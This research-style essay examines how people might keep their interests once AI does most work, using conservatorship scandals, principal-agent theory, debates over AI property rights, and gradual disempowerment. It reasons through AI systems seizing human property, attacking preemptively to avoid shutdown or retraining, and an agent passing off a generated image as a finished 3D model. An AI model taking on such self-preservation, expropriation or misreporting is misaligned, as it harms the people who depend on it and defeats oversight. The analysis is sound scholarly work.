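# Protecting human interests once people hold no economic leverage over AI systems

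## People who depend on agents they cannot bargain with

People protect their interests partly through legal rights and partly through being needed. An employer who wants workers has to pay them, and a government that wants taxes and soldiers has to keep much of the population willing to supply both. If artificial intelligence (AI) systems came to do nearly all useful work, people would have only their rights to protect them, and they would depend on agents more capable than they are. An agent here is any person, firm or AI system that acts on someone else's behalf, and the beneficiary is the person it is supposed to act for. Some people already depend on more capable agents with little besides legal rights to protect them.

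After Grace Brown of Ventura County, California, developed dementia, a court appointed a professional conservator, Angelique Friend. (A conservator makes decisions for an adult whom a court has judged unable to make them.) Brown had $1.1 million at the time. CalMatters, a Californian news organisation, reviewed the court file and found that between 2020 and 2023 Friend paid $873,000 of Brown's money, nearly 80% of it, to a home-care company that Friend's husband had founded. In a tentative ruling, the judge noted that at least $583,000 had been paid without the court's prior approval and said he wanted to discuss making Friend repay it. His final order approved the charges. No transcript of the hearing exists, so the reason for the change is not on the public record.

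Friend says that she disclosed her link to the company, that the court approved the payments and that the care was in her clients' interest. Several clients' families complained to the court and to the Professional Fiduciaries Bureau, the state agency that licenses fiduciaries. CalMatters (2026) found no record of the bureau acting on the complaints, and a bureau spokesperson said that it relies on judges to monitor such arrangements. In March 2026, weeks after the first article, a newly appointed judge ruled that Friend had broken court rules in three cases by hiring her husband as her lawyer at her clients' expense. CalMatters (2026) reported that he could not undo the years of approvals his predecessor had signed. Friend disputes applying his view to arrangements that the court had previously allowed.

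Brown owned her money throughout, and California's court rules generally forbid arrangements of this kind, but she could not withhold anything that the judge, the bureau or the conservator needed. Her case is extreme, and dependence on a stranger does not always end badly. *Guardianship Remedy VS Enabler*, from the US National Center on Elder Abuse (NCEA), describes a 104-year-old woman with dementia who lived in the basement of someone claiming to be her granddaughter. The supposed granddaughter had emptied the woman's bank account and mortgaged her house. The woman had no more bargaining power than Brown, but she had a better guardian. A guardianship programme obtained a restraining order, found her housing and round-the-clock care, and took the financial matter to the district attorney.

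### What people can withhold today

Economic leverage is the power to win concessions by withholding something others need, such as labour, skill or purchases. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) list its forms in *Gradual Disempowerment*. Workers strike or avoid industries they dislike, and consumers boycott. States have needed citizens to run the economy and the administration, pay taxes and fight. Following the sociologist Charles Tilly, Kulveit and colleagues trace much of the growth of responsive government to that need. Even autocrats need some popular acquiescence. People often benefit from being needed without having to bargain. For example, a state that needs educated workers builds schools even if its rulers care little about the pupils.

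Full automation would weaken each form of leverage in a different way. A strike fails when the employer has another workforce, and an industry that people refuse to work in can use AI instead. A state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits has little reason to ask its citizens what they want in return. Military service and the threat of revolt are linked, because a government could send machines against a crowd instead of soldiers who might refuse. Leverage from consumer spending might last longest. Such spending makes up around 70% of US output, by Kulveit and colleagues' figures, but people have money to spend mainly because they work, and pay for labour has made up about 60% of output for over a century.

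Earlier machines did not leave people without economic leverage, and the economist Myerson (2026) offers a reason in *An Economic Perspective on the Potential Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*. Motors replaced muscle, but electric circuits carried information quickly over long distances, which made human brains more useful. Large organisations hired millions of literate people to process that information, and Myerson thinks this new middle class may have helped democracy to spread. AI substitutes for human brains, and he expects larger organisations with fewer people directing them, though he calls all such predictions informed speculation.

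People can lose their wages, their wealth, or the power to defend either without losing the others, though discussions of automation often treat these losses as one. A pensioner in good health has no wage but keeps savings, a vote and the ability to change banks. A young worker may own nothing and still be able to strike. Brown had no wage to lose, but she lost the power to defend her wealth and then lost most of it. A basic income paid by the state would make up for lost wages but would not restore people's power to defend what they have, because the state could also cut the payments. Kulveit and colleagues similarly distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay rich while their share of influence shrinks, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to afford necessities.

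### How far automation has gone

The question arises only if AI systems do nearly all useful work, and at present they do not. In the Remote Labor Index, a test built from real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video and data analysis, human evaluators judge whether an AI agent's work is at least as good as a paid professional's. The best agent passed on 2.5% of projects when the index came out and on 15.8% about eight months later, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the tasks in such tests are well defined and fairly self-contained, so even high scores would not mean that AI had automated whole professions. Companies nonetheless attributed more than 100,000 job cuts to AI in the first half of 2026, according to a Challenger,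 Gray & Christmas count cited in the Center for AI Safety's *The AI Wage Loss Dashboard Is Live*.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts for a commercial AI system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happens, the median forecast date was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, who have strong forecasting records.

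The milestone may arrive sooner than these dates. The same experts expected that by the end of 2026 the best model would complete software tasks that take a skilled person 3.4 hours, with an 80% success rate. One model had already reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed in May. But the milestone would not end human leverage, because it leaves out physical work, and a system that costs five times as much as a person will not replace that person everywhere. Myerson expects displaced office workers to move towards jobs looking after local places and people, where employers would still need them.

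### Why agents fail the people they act for

Economists call Brown's difficulty the principal-agent problem, where the principal is whoever delegates the task. The problem begins when the agent's interests differ from the principal's. In Brown's case, every hour of care she bought was revenue for a company owned by her conservator's husband.

The agent also knows things that the beneficiary does not. When another client's family objected to the arrangement, the judge replied that the company tended to charge at or slightly below the market rate, which was enough for the court. But a fair hourly rate does not show how many hours a patient needs, and the person ordering the hours was best placed to know that.

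An agent can also act out of sight. CalMatters' *The state says he stole millions from California seniors* reports California prosecutors' allegation that Gregory Oveross, a fiduciary in the Los Angeles area, altered bank statements and court reports for more than six years while stealing over $6 million from clients. He has pleaded not guilty. If the allegation is true, the courts were checking him against documents he had altered.

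A beneficiary who could see everything the agent did would need only a contract that punished neglect. But monitoring takes money, time and skill, so most beneficiaries do a little of it and accept some loss. That loss, plus the expense of monitoring, is the agency cost. Contracts also cannot cover every situation in advance, which is why Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, propose using the economics of incomplete contracts to understand AI systems that depart from what their principals want.

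The economist Robin Hanson (2019), in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, argues that these problems do not get worse when the agent is smarter than the beneficiary. Economists have found that relying on agents is harder when information and actions are hidden, when outcomes are noisy, and when agents are hard to replace or can easily coordinate, but they have not found that it is harder when agents are smart. Their models usually assume perfectly rational agents, yet the losses they predict are only modest. Hanson imagines a rich twelve-year-old, perhaps a king or queen, who needs people to manage a fortune or a kingdom, and suspects that the child does better when the candidates are more able.

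Carlier and Davidson (2020), in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, searched for models that could settle the matter and consulted contract theorists. They found two papers in which the principal reasons less well than the agent, though they do not describe how they searched, so there may be more. A bigger problem is that nearly all principal-agent models assume the principal knows every action open to the agent. This rules out the danger at issue, which is that a cleverer agent will think of something the principal never thought to forbid. The modest losses in the literature are therefore weak evidence for Hanson's view and no evidence against it.

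Stuart Armstrong raises a deeper objection in *And the AI would have got away with it too if* (2019). He observes that human agents do betray their principals when they can get away with it, so Hanson's argument holds only where institutions or rivals can stop them. The young monarch can safely hire the ablest regent if courts and rival nobles are watching, but without them the ablest regent is the most dangerous. Carlier and Davidson offer the partial reply that if nobody could enforce contracts with AI systems, people would notice and stop using them. That works only while people are able to stop. Brown could not simply dismiss her conservator, and a society that had handed its farms and power stations to AI systems might find it about as hard to take them back.

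Checking AI work is already difficult. In one Remote Labor Index project, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, but it had made the picture with an image generator, and the 3D model the picture was supposed to show was malformed. When the Center for AI Safety tried an AI judge in place of human evaluators, the judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people had accepted 6.25%. The judge ranked the models in roughly the right order, so AI overseers can be useful, but a client who relied on this one would have paid for a lot of bad work.

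### What can protect a beneficiary

A beneficiary can leave for another agent, complain, or vote for people who will change the rules. An outside enforcer can hold the agent to account. Even without these pressures, the agent may behave well out of loyalty or self-interest.

Exit and the agent's self-interest depend most directly on leverage. Leaving hurts an agent only if the beneficiary's business is worth keeping, and it helps beneficiaries only if they can find and recognise a better agent. People who lost their jobs but kept their wealth could still use exit for a time. Self-interest protects whoever controls the agent's rewards, who may not be the beneficiary. The US Department of Justice's *Guardianship Overview* explains that professional guardians generally take their fees from the assets of the person in their care. But judges appoint them, so a guardian who wants more work has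 to please judges.

People can still complain after losing all economic leverage, as the Ventura County families did for years, but complaining may achieve little. Voting is more promising, since people do not need a job to vote. However, governments might not keep respecting the votes of people whose work and taxes they no longer needed.

Courts, regulators and attorneys general exist partly to protect people who cannot act for themselves, and they can enforce fiduciary duty, the legal duty to act loyally and carefully for another person. They keep these powers when the beneficiary loses leverage, but they may have less reason to use them. In Ventura County, the bureau left the matter to the judge, who approved what Friend submitted. Reporters and a second judge corrected this, although nothing Brown could do would have helped or hurt them. This is encouraging because it means protection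 does not always require leverage, but the correction came after most of her money was gone.

An agent's loyalty requires nothing from the beneficiary, but it is the hardest protection to verify. It may also be where AI agents differ most from human ones. A commenter on Carlier and Davidson's essay wrote that people delegate to an AI system by setting its motives, not by drawing up a contract with it. If developers could set motives reliably, much of the agency problem would never arise.

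### What human institutions can show about AI

Nobody has yet lived in an economy that AI agents run, so the evidence has to come from other situations. Hanson advised Carlier and Davidson to look for past cases as strange as the future they had in mind, and they thought of kings killed by their own protectors. Trusts, pension funds and guardianships are less dramatic but better documented. They show how agents behave when they have a legal duty to be loyal and the beneficiary cannot check, and who enforces that duty in practice.

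The main limit of this evidence is that human trustees and guardians live in a society that still needs human work. Brown had no leverage, but the people around her did. The reporters had readers, the judges answered to a state that depends on its citizens, and a guardian needs a licence, an income and the goodwill of colleagues. Some of the protection that the law seems to give helpless people may come from other people's leverage, and could fade if they lost it. Successes in the human record are therefore weaker evidence than failures, because a rule that protects wards today might stop working in a fully automated economy, while one that already fails is unlikely to do better there.

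The comparison can also be too pessimistic. People who lose their work to AI keep their mental faculties, unlike Brown, so they could still read accounts, organise and go to court. A developer can also test an AI system thousands of times before putting it in charge of anyone's savings, which no court can do with a conservator.

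## The case that property law will protect people

People who lose their economic leverage may still own houses, savings and shares, and they could live on these if the law kept protecting their property. The economist Robin Hanson, who doubts that clever agents are harder to control, made this case early in *Prefer Law to Values* (2009). He recalls asking his students what kind of robots they would want in future, and most wanted robots that were weak, stupid and easy to kill. At a workshop that autumn, most of the two dozen experts accepted very capable robots but thought it vital that the robots have the right values.

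Hanson thinks both groups missed what matters most. Someone forced to emigrate would want a country that had a use for their skills, sold good things cheaply and kept thieves in check. They would not look for one whose people were short and sickly, or choose by studying surveys of the residents' values. A person choosing where to retire would care less about the demand for skills but just as much about theft. Once robots are vastly more capable than people, everyone will be in the retiree's position, and what will matter most is that robots respect property. If they do, human savings could buy "a comfortable if not central place" in a very rich world.

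The plan depends on robots using the same law among themselves as they use with people. A foreigner who retires to Portugal is fairly safe because the courts that protect their house also protect everyone else's. Hanson repeats the advice in *Chalmers Reply #2* and adds that people should put less emphasis on the distinction between humans and robots.

In 2009 he did not explain why robots would keep extending their law to people too weak to insist on it. *Might law save us from uncaring AI* takes up his idea and offers two reasons, neither of which requires robots to feel sympathy. First, anyone who wants to rob a weak minority must recruit most of the powerful, and each attempt to recruit someone risks exposure and punishment. Second, if the plot succeeds, everyone learns that a majority can form to rob a minority, and many of the winners have to worry that they will be robbed next.

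### Why AI owners might protect idle human owners

*The case for AI property rights*, by Guive Assadi, takes the second reason furthest. Assadi works for Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to AI laboratories. He proposes that AI systems with stable goals should be free to earn wages, make contracts and own property. People would no longer own such systems, but they could own land, chip factories and other companies, and would live on income from property rather than work.

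Assadi argues that secure property gives owners a reason to work and invest, because they can keep what they produce. If a powerful group takes a weaker group's property without compensation, the remaining owners realise that they could be next, so they work and invest less. This leaves less for everyone to buy, including the group that took the property. AI systems that owned property and traded with one another would also be worse off, the argument goes, so they would leave human property alone even if they could easily seize it.

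Assadi's example is Alaska, whose private and state property he values at roughly $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and they would win any war. He allows that Americans care about Alaskans, but he thinks they don't seize the property mainly because no American property owner would feel safe afterwards. In *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, an interview for the podcast AXRP, Daniel Filan replied that Alaskans own guns and resemble other Americans. They also work and vote. Assadi calls Alaska a hypothetical and does not offer it as evidence.

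War Communism, the Bolsheviks' policy from 1918 to 1921, is a real case of mass expropriation. They nationalised industry without compensation, requisitioned crops from peasants and suppressed private trade. By Assadi's figures, industrial output fell by 80%, urban wages by about two thirds and the grain harvest by 40%, while Moscow and Petrograd lost almost 60% of their people. Russia was also fighting a civil war, so the policy cannot account for all of this. More importantly, the Bolsheviks took from people whose work they needed. Peasants who expect to lose their harvest sow less, but rentiers have no work to cut back. So although the collapse is good evidence that taking from producers damages an economy, it is poor evidence that taking from people who produce nothing would do the same.

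Assadi argues that AI systems would have a reason to defend the property of people who are no longer useful, because each rank of system expects to become useless itself. Imagine three ranks, with A the least capable, B in the middle and C the most capable. If B and C took human property because humans had become useless, the A systems would see that useless owners lose what they own. They would also expect newer systems to make them useless one day, when they would still hold the property they had saved. The B systems could reason in the same way about their own future.

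The case for property law does not depend on AI systems caring about people. Assadi doubts that respect for property is a human instinct that machines would lack, because hunter-gatherers typically force skilled hunters to share their kills. He thinks owners respect each other's property because each expects the others to do so. Even a system whose only goal was to acquire paperclips could work for wages and buy them, which would be less risky than a revolt.

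### Taking only from the useless

Filan's main objection is that AI owners could adopt a narrower rule, under which only those who do useful work keep their property. This rule would preserve the incentive to work. Assadi answers that systems that are useful today will later become useless, and Filan agrees that this is plausible as long as AI keeps improving.

Upgrades might keep a system useful indefinitely. Assadi asks why people could not be upgraded too. Filan replies that engineers can design an AI system to be easy to upgrade, but evolution did not design the brain that way. He then imagines an economy in which the most capable systems do 60% of the work, weaker systems do 40% and people do none. In this economy, the top systems have no reason to worry about their own future, but Assadi suggests the weaker ones might strike, or at least demand higher wages, if they saw humans robbed.

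But Filan points out that the top systems could destroy the weaker ones and run copies of themselves on the same computers, which gives them a motive that human conquerors lack. Assadi replies that threatened systems could wreck the computers first. He adds that an economy will probably always need small, cheap systems for repetitive work, so the conquerors would have to build replacements. Filan thinks it's an open question whether owners could make valuable computers hard to destroy.

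By this stage, people are safe only because weaker AI systems have leverage and would use it. Those systems would have to see an attack on humans as a threat to themselves, and they might not. *Might law save us from uncaring AI* warns that robbing a group may look like a special case if the boundary around the group is obvious and clearer than any other in society. The boundary between humans and AI systems is about as clear as any. The essay recommends blurring it with a wide variety of robots and human-robot mixtures, and advises against separate laws for the two groups.

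People do not reliably protect others from a harm just because it could later happen to them. Anyone in Ventura County could develop dementia and need a conservator, so everyone there had a reason to want Grace Brown's money well guarded. But that shared interest did not lead to effective scrutiny while she still had most of her money.

Filan similarly notes that people kill pigs without worrying that they are setting an example for more capable AI systems. Assadi answers that pigs cannot make or keep agreements. He adds that most people have never considered that AI systems might judge them for killing pigs, whereas AI systems will know that successors are coming. Assadi also says that perhaps he should go back to being vegetarian. Filan replies that most people who work on AI risk still eat meat, although they have certainly thought about such successors.

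### Arrangements that would leave people out

AI systems would have less reason to keep the present rules if a different system of property suited them better. Assadi considers three alternatives.

The argument would no longer apply if a single superintelligent system owned everything, because it would not need anyone else to feel secure. This could happen only if one system outgrew the rest of the world very quickly. Assadi relies on a model by Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth, in which the outcome depends on how many times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. Progress accelerates if the number is above one and fizzles out if it is below. He thinks the recent figure is about as likely to be above one as below it. But past progress also drew on growing supplies of chips and data, which would not have time to expand during a sudden acceleration, so he puts the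 chance of such an acceleration at 5–10%.

Property rights might instead belong only to systems that coordinate far better than people can. If such systems could act as one, they would not need property rights to keep the peace among themselves. Assadi doubts that they could act as one, because even perfectly rational parties fail to reach agreements when they have secrets to protect or cannot bind their future selves. The parties might build a "treaty bot" together to enforce a deal, but one of them could hide a back door in it.

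Assadi also denies that a gap in skill normally leads to robbery. Amazon uses contracts and software that a man selling ice cream on the beach would not understand, yet it leaves his property alone. But the police and courts that protect the seller do not belong to Amazon, which weakens the comparison. In an economy run by AI systems, the police and courts might well be AI systems too.

The remaining possibility is that AI systems respect only each other's property. Assadi replies that the world can divide in countless ways, and most divisions never lead to war. Alliances could just as easily include both humans and AI systems. He thinks a division between humans and AI systems becomes dangerous mainly if people treat AI systems as slaves, which is another reason to let them own property.

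A company may have little reason to pay to build a system that keeps its own wages. Assadi expects companies to train systems that want to hand most of their wages over. Filan objects that a company able to do that could train a system to do whatever people wanted, so property rights would hardly matter. Assadi largely agrees about the first systems, but he expects their values to drift over later generations and wants property law in place before that happens.

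### What conquerors took

Critics often point to technologically advanced societies that robbed weaker ones. Assadi responds that conquerors seldom took everything. He says the Mongols considered killing the Chinese and turning their fields into pasture, but decided to tax them instead. The Aztec royal family joined the Spanish nobility. He considers Tasmania and the Native Americans the hardest cases for his view.

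In Assadi's account, rising seas cut Tasmania off from Australia about 12,000 years ago, and its small population gradually lost much of its technology. When Europeans arrived around 1800, they found no government to negotiate with. They killed many Tasmanians in scattered fighting and sent the survivors to a penal colony, where most died. Descendants of Tasmanian women and seal hunters are still alive today. Assadi concedes that taking everything may have been rational for the settlers. He argues that AI will be different because the gap in ability will open gradually and people and AI systems will have shared a system of property from the start.

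The Cherokees shared much more of a system with the Americans. According to Assadi, Thomas Jefferson planned to press Native Americans to take up modern farming, which needs less land, and then to acquire the land this freed up through half-forced sales. The Cherokees adopted both the farming and a government modelled on the American one. Settlers moved onto their land anyway, and Andrew Jackson's administration broke the treaties and expelled them. Assadi calls this irrational as well as wrong, because other tribes stopped trusting American promises and later wars became more costly.

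He may be right about those costs, but his theory predicts different ones. He does not suggest that white landowners began to doubt their titles or stopped investing in their farms. Everyone could see which group was losing its land, and owners outside that group had little reason to think they would be next. The case fits Filan's narrower rule better than Assadi's general one. Formal ownership did not reliably protect Native Americans later either, including the Osage after oil made them rich.

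Filan also worries that if one AI system tried to take human property, the others would have less reason to hold back. Even if taking it were never rational, each system might have a 0.5% chance of trying. With 100 such systems acting independently, the chance that at least one would try is about 39%. Assadi finds this somewhat concerning, and hopes that AI systems would police one another as the United States should have policed its settlers.

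He also accepts that Jefferson's plan, which would have taken most but not all of the land, was economically rational. His argument is therefore much stronger against total expropriation than partial. Assadi estimates the risk of human extinction or enslavement at 5–10% if AI systems have property rights, and perhaps twice that if they do not. In either case, he expects wars and revolutions to continue and some people to lose their property in them.

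### Taxes for people who own nothing

Secure property rights do not help people who own nothing. Dwarkesh Patel, in the first post of a series called *Classical Liberal AGI*, wants AI systems to accept taxes as well as property law, so that governments can pay everyone an income. He compares AI systems to American workers who earn $100,000 or more. By his figures, about 20% of these workers' income goes to old people. Few of them would give that much to a 70-year-old stranger out of kindness, but they pay because becoming an outlaw or leaving the country would be worse. They might leave if the tax rate were 99% or if the law forbade them to work, so Patel warns against putting AI systems in that position.

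The comparison with retirees does show that workers will put up with large transfers to people they have never met. But it depends on how much workers would lose by leaving, and Patel's reasons for thinking AI systems would lose a lot mostly apply to the early years. People will start out owning the computers, factories and power contracts, so AI systems that cooperate will grow faster than those that set up on their own. This economic leverage will fade as AI systems acquire factories. Workers also have other reasons to accept the transfers, since retirees vote and most workers expect to retire.

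### Peace through trade

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) also want AI systems to own property and make contracts, but they expect peace to come from trade. They start from today's law, under which an AI system is its developer's property. A developer has a strong reason to shut down or retrain a system whose goals differ from the developer's, so a system able to resist has a reason to attack first.

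In one model, humans and AI systems are two players, each of which can attack the other or ignore it. If both ignore each other, each gets a payoff of 3,000. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000. Each player therefore does better by attacking, whatever the other does. It gets 5,000 instead of 3,000 if the other ignores it, and 1,000 instead of nothing if the other attacks. So both attack and get 1,000 each, although both would have got 3,000 if neither had attacked. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

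A contract not to fight would not help, because a side that broke it and won could destroy the courts. Smaller contracts are easier to enforce. For example, an AI system might agree to design a vaccine in return for computing time, and a court could order either side to provide what it owes. In Salib and Goldstein's model, each exchange is worth 3 to each side, and they can keep trading as long as neither attacks. After 1,667 exchanges, each side has gained 5,001, more than it could have won by attacking.

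The model leaves out impatience, the tendency to value later gains less. Salib and Goldstein say that including it would generally just increase the number of exchanges needed. But with these numbers, if each exchange is worth 0.1% less to a player than the one before, an endless series adds up to only 3,000, which is less than the player would gain by attacking. The numbers are only schematic, and larger gains from each exchange would make trade worth more than attacking again. Even then, a side that expects an attack still does best to attack first, so each side needs some assurance that the other won't attack. Salib and Goldstein think that legal rights for AI systems could provide it.

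Trade also requires people to have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein state that if people have nothing to offer, these rights will not make them safer, and AI systems will do best by seizing people's resources. People can sell their land and minerals only once, so for lasting safety their work has to stay valuable.

Human labor could stay valuable even if AI systems were better at everything. In Salib and Goldstein's example, a tax lawyer bills clients $1,000 an hour and could complete her own tax return in half an hour. She still saves money by paying an accountant $300, because half an hour of her time is worth $500. An AI system short of chips might likewise pay people to look after its servers and save its computing power for better uses. This works only if people do not use up whatever the system is short of. If it is short of energy, keeping people alive would use energy it needs,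 and it would do better to "let humans starve in the dark" and take the power supply.

Salib and Goldstein's argument is therefore about how people might keep some economic leverage. One rule they suggest would deliberately prolong that leverage by forbidding AI systems to get better at certain tasks that people still do best. Once nobody needs people's work or resources, only an argument like Assadi's still applies.

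### When taking would pay

A hypothetical calculation illustrates how much Assadi's argument requires. Suppose a coalition of AI systems has wealth *W* and could take all human wealth, *H*, but doing so would raise by *q* the chance that it later loses its own wealth. Its expected loss is *qW* and its gain is *H*, so it refrains when *q* exceeds *H/W*.

If people own 1% of all wealth and the coalition owns the rest, the coalition holds back if taking human property adds more than 1/99, or about one percentage point, to its risk of ruin. If people own 50%, this threshold is 50/50, or 100%, so only certain ruin would deter it. A more cautious coalition would assume that ruin meant losing the stolen wealth along with its own. Its threshold would then equal the human share, 1% in the first case and 50% in the second.

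On these assumptions, people are safest when they own little compared with AI systems, and the dilution of human ownership might leave them in that position anyway. One per cent of a vast economy could still support everyone comfortably, as Hanson hopes, if it were spread widely enough. A smaller coalition would be harder to deter, though also less able to win. If it held 20% of all wealth and people held 1%, deterring it would take an added risk of more than 5%.

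The calculation leaves out the cost of fighting people who resist and the output lost when other owners become afraid, both of which would make taking property less attractive. It also leaves out hatred and ideology, which can lead a group to take property at a loss, as Assadi believes Jackson did.

The most serious omission is that *q* depends on what other AI systems conclude from the taking. If they conclude that any owner could be next, *q* may be large enough to keep even substantial human wealth safe. If they conclude that only humans are at risk, *q* is close to zero and even 1% is worth taking. A coalition could also hardly raise *q* if it took a little at a time, through taxes and fees that most other owners would not regard as expropriation.

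## The case that ownership without power erodes

People could keep every share and title deed they own and still lose control over what happens to them. Kulveit and colleagues argue that ordinary competition could cause this without theft or revolt. They call the process gradual disempowerment, a slow loss of human influence over the economy, the state and culture as AI systems replace people in all three.

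The argument is that institutions serve people because people steer them. People steer markets and governments deliberately, by voting and by choosing what to buy. They also steer them without meaning to, because institutions run on human work and judgement. Officials who think an order is wrong can delay it or leak it, and managers have to live in the towns their factories pollute. This second kind of control has always been present, so nobody knows how well institutions would serve people without it.

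People would lose control through voting and through buying together. An election changes what a government does only if officials, judges and soldiers accept the result, and today they are people with their own reasons to accept it. If AI systems did their work, the effect of a vote would depend on how someone had set up those systems. People would also have less influence through what they buy as their wages disappeared.

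Losses in one area also make losses in the others more likely. Companies that employ almost nobody can still lobby for rules that let them automate further, and a state that depends on their taxes has reason to agree. Books, films and news produced by AI systems might then make the arrangement seem natural. *Memetic Capture* (2026) treats culture as the most fundamental of these areas, because it gives people the values they use to judge companies and governments. As evidence, it claims that social media algorithms have already radicalised politics and shifted elections, but it cites only a work from 2014, which cannot show what happened in later elections.

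The process could start before AI systems can do whole jobs alone. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, argues that people will first have to compete with teams of humans and AI assistants. These teams might win because they are efficient, even if their work reflects human values less faithfully than purely human work.

For property owners, it matters whether disempowerment is relative or absolute. Someone whose income doubles while the economy grows a hundredfold is richer than before but has a fiftieth of their former share. Hanson's comfortable retirees would be in this position, and he sees nothing wrong with it. Kulveit and colleagues worry that this comfort would not last. If the AI economy later needed the retirees' farmland or electricity, they could do little to keep it because their share of influence would be negligible.

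### States that do not need their citizens

Drago and Laine (2025) argue in *The Intelligence Curse* that states and large companies have two incentives to look after ordinary people: people bring in taxes and profits, and they can threaten the position of those in charge through votes or unrest. Income tax, for example, makes schools, roads and honest courts worth paying for. AI that replaced human labour would remove the first incentive and weaken the second.

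The reasoning comes from research on rentier states, which get most of their income from a resource such as oil. Such a state needs enough roads and workers to get the oil to a port. Educating everyone else costs money without bringing any in, and citizens who stay poor find it hard to demand more.

Drago and Laine expect AI to have a stronger effect than oil. Oil states still need people to run the industry, the army and the ministries, but AI with good enough robots could do all of those jobs. A government that expects its oil to run out also has some reason to develop other skills, whereas AI will not run out. A common reply is that some work, such as teaching, will stay human because people prefer it that way. Drago and Laine answer that parents may well want human teachers, but a state with no use for educated workers has little reason to pay for schools.

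These incentives do not determine what a government will do. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar resource income per head between 1995 and 2014, and each was ruled by a single autocrat from the 1970s on. Yet by 2010 child mortality in Oman had fallen to 9 per thousand births, while infant mortality in Equatorial Guinea was still 109. *Position* (2026), a paper proposing a tax on AI use, claims that most people in oil states such as Oman live in abject poverty, which is hard to reconcile with those figures. Its argument for passing the tax early, while governments still have a reason to care what citizens need, is stronger.

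Norway did best. Its oil fund holds more than $300,000 per citizen, but the country was already a stable democracy with an honest civil service when it found the oil. Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their revenue as a warning sign. Corporate taxes made up 11.5% of revenue in the average OECD country in 2022, whereas oil provides about 30% of Norway's and 75% of Saudi Arabia's. Mining provides about a third of revenue in the Democratic Republic of Congo, where roughly three quarters of people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024. Norway and Congo are almost level on this measure, so it doesn't show which government looks after its people.

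### The landowners who missed the factories

Even under a government that respects property, owners may lose their position. The AI researcher Beren Millidge uses the landed aristocracy as a test case. Before the Industrial Revolution, landowners in most societies held nearly all the capital and controlled politics. They were well placed to provide the enormous investment that factories, canals and railways needed, but over the next one or two centuries they went from ruling class to minor players, in many countries peacefully. Millidge gives five reasons to expect the same to happen to people who own the capital in an AI economy.

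Ownership can erode when the valuable kind of capital changes. Landowners held farmland while factories earned the high returns. People today own houses and shares, but future wealth may come from computing power or from kinds of AI system that nobody has built yet.

Owners would find it hard to avoid this by buying a little of everything. An index fund holds companies already on the stock market, but in an upheaval most growth comes from new ones. Many industrialists started with a small loan and reinvested their profits, so they had little need to sell shares to outsiders.

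Owners also fail to capture all the value that others create with their property. A landlord knew roughly what a field would yield and could set a rent that took almost everything the tenant had to spare. He had no idea what a cotton mill on the same ground would earn, so the mill owner kept whatever it earned above the rent. People who rent out computing power to AI systems would know just as little about what the systems could earn with it, and the systems could save what the owners failed to charge.

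Those savings then earn returns of their own. Millidge thinks established owners usually capture less than half of the value growth creates, and even a small loss shrinks their share if it continues long enough.

Millidge's last reason is that shareholders have little say in how a company is run. Managers know far more about the company and care more about each decision, while shareholders spread their attention over many companies. Grace Brown's conservator had the same advantage over her. If AI systems managed companies too fast for anyone to follow, Millidge thinks people might lose practical control while still owning nearly everything.

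The decline of the aristocracy supports only part of this argument. Landowners lost their position to industrialists, people who had a legal right to keep their profits. An AI system without that right cannot save for itself, so any rent a landlord fails to charge goes to the system's owner. Changes in the form of capital would then move wealth from some people to others, as they did in the nineteenth century. Wealth would leave human hands only if AI systems could own it, or could control wealth that a human owned in name only. Assadi's proposal to let AI systems own property is meant to protect human owners, but it would also start to reduce their share of wealth.

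### How fast a share shrinks

Suppose people own everything at the start and lose 1% of what they hold to new owners in each round of growth. After *n* rounds they have 0.99 to the power *n* of the total, which is about half after 69 rounds, 37% after 100 and 13% after 200. If they lose 5% each round instead, they have only 0.6% after 100 rounds.

People who lose 1% of their share of total wealth each round can still become much richer. If total wealth grows by 5% a round, it is about 131 times larger after 100 rounds. These people would keep about 37% of their original share, so they would have about 48 times the wealth they started with. Their wealth rises as long as the economy grows by slightly more than 1% a round. Millidge grants that people might enjoy extraordinary abundance while their share of the economy falls towards zero. He thinks many descendants of aristocrats live better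 than they would have without the Industrial Revolution.

But when people bid for something in fixed supply, their share of all wealth matters more than the total they own. The Earth will have no more land after 100 rounds than before. Owners with 37% of all wealth could afford a good part of it, while owners with 0.6% could be outbid for almost any of it. Millidge therefore thinks human survival may depend on how much AI systems want the same resources as people, especially energy.

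The 37% figure also assumes that people lose 1% of everything they hold each round. If they instead lose 1% of only the new wealth they would otherwise have gained, and the economy grows by 5% a round, they still have 95% after 100 rounds. If the economy doubles every round, they have 61%. Rapid growth brings the result closer to that of Millidge's formula because most wealth is new. The rounds have no specified length, so none of these figures implies a date.

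Wealth could also flow back to people through taxes. Suppose taxes return 1% of AI systems' wealth to people each round. The human share then falls towards half and stays there, because at that point the same amount flows each way. If taxes return 4%, the share settles at 80%. So it need not shrink to nothing, as long as a government can and will keep collecting the tax.

### Which people would own the machines

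This arithmetic treats humanity as a single owner, but Trammell and Patel (2025) argue in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that very few people would own the capital. They start from the economist Thomas Piketty's claim that wealth tends to concentrate because the rich save more and earn higher returns. They think he was wrong about the past, when capital needed workers. A third hammer is of little use to someone with two hands, so as the rich accumulated machines, the return on each machine fell and wages rose. If robots could use the hammers themselves, accumulating machines would no longer have this effect. Owners of capital, who have historically received 20–40% of income in rich countries, would eventually receive nearly all of it.

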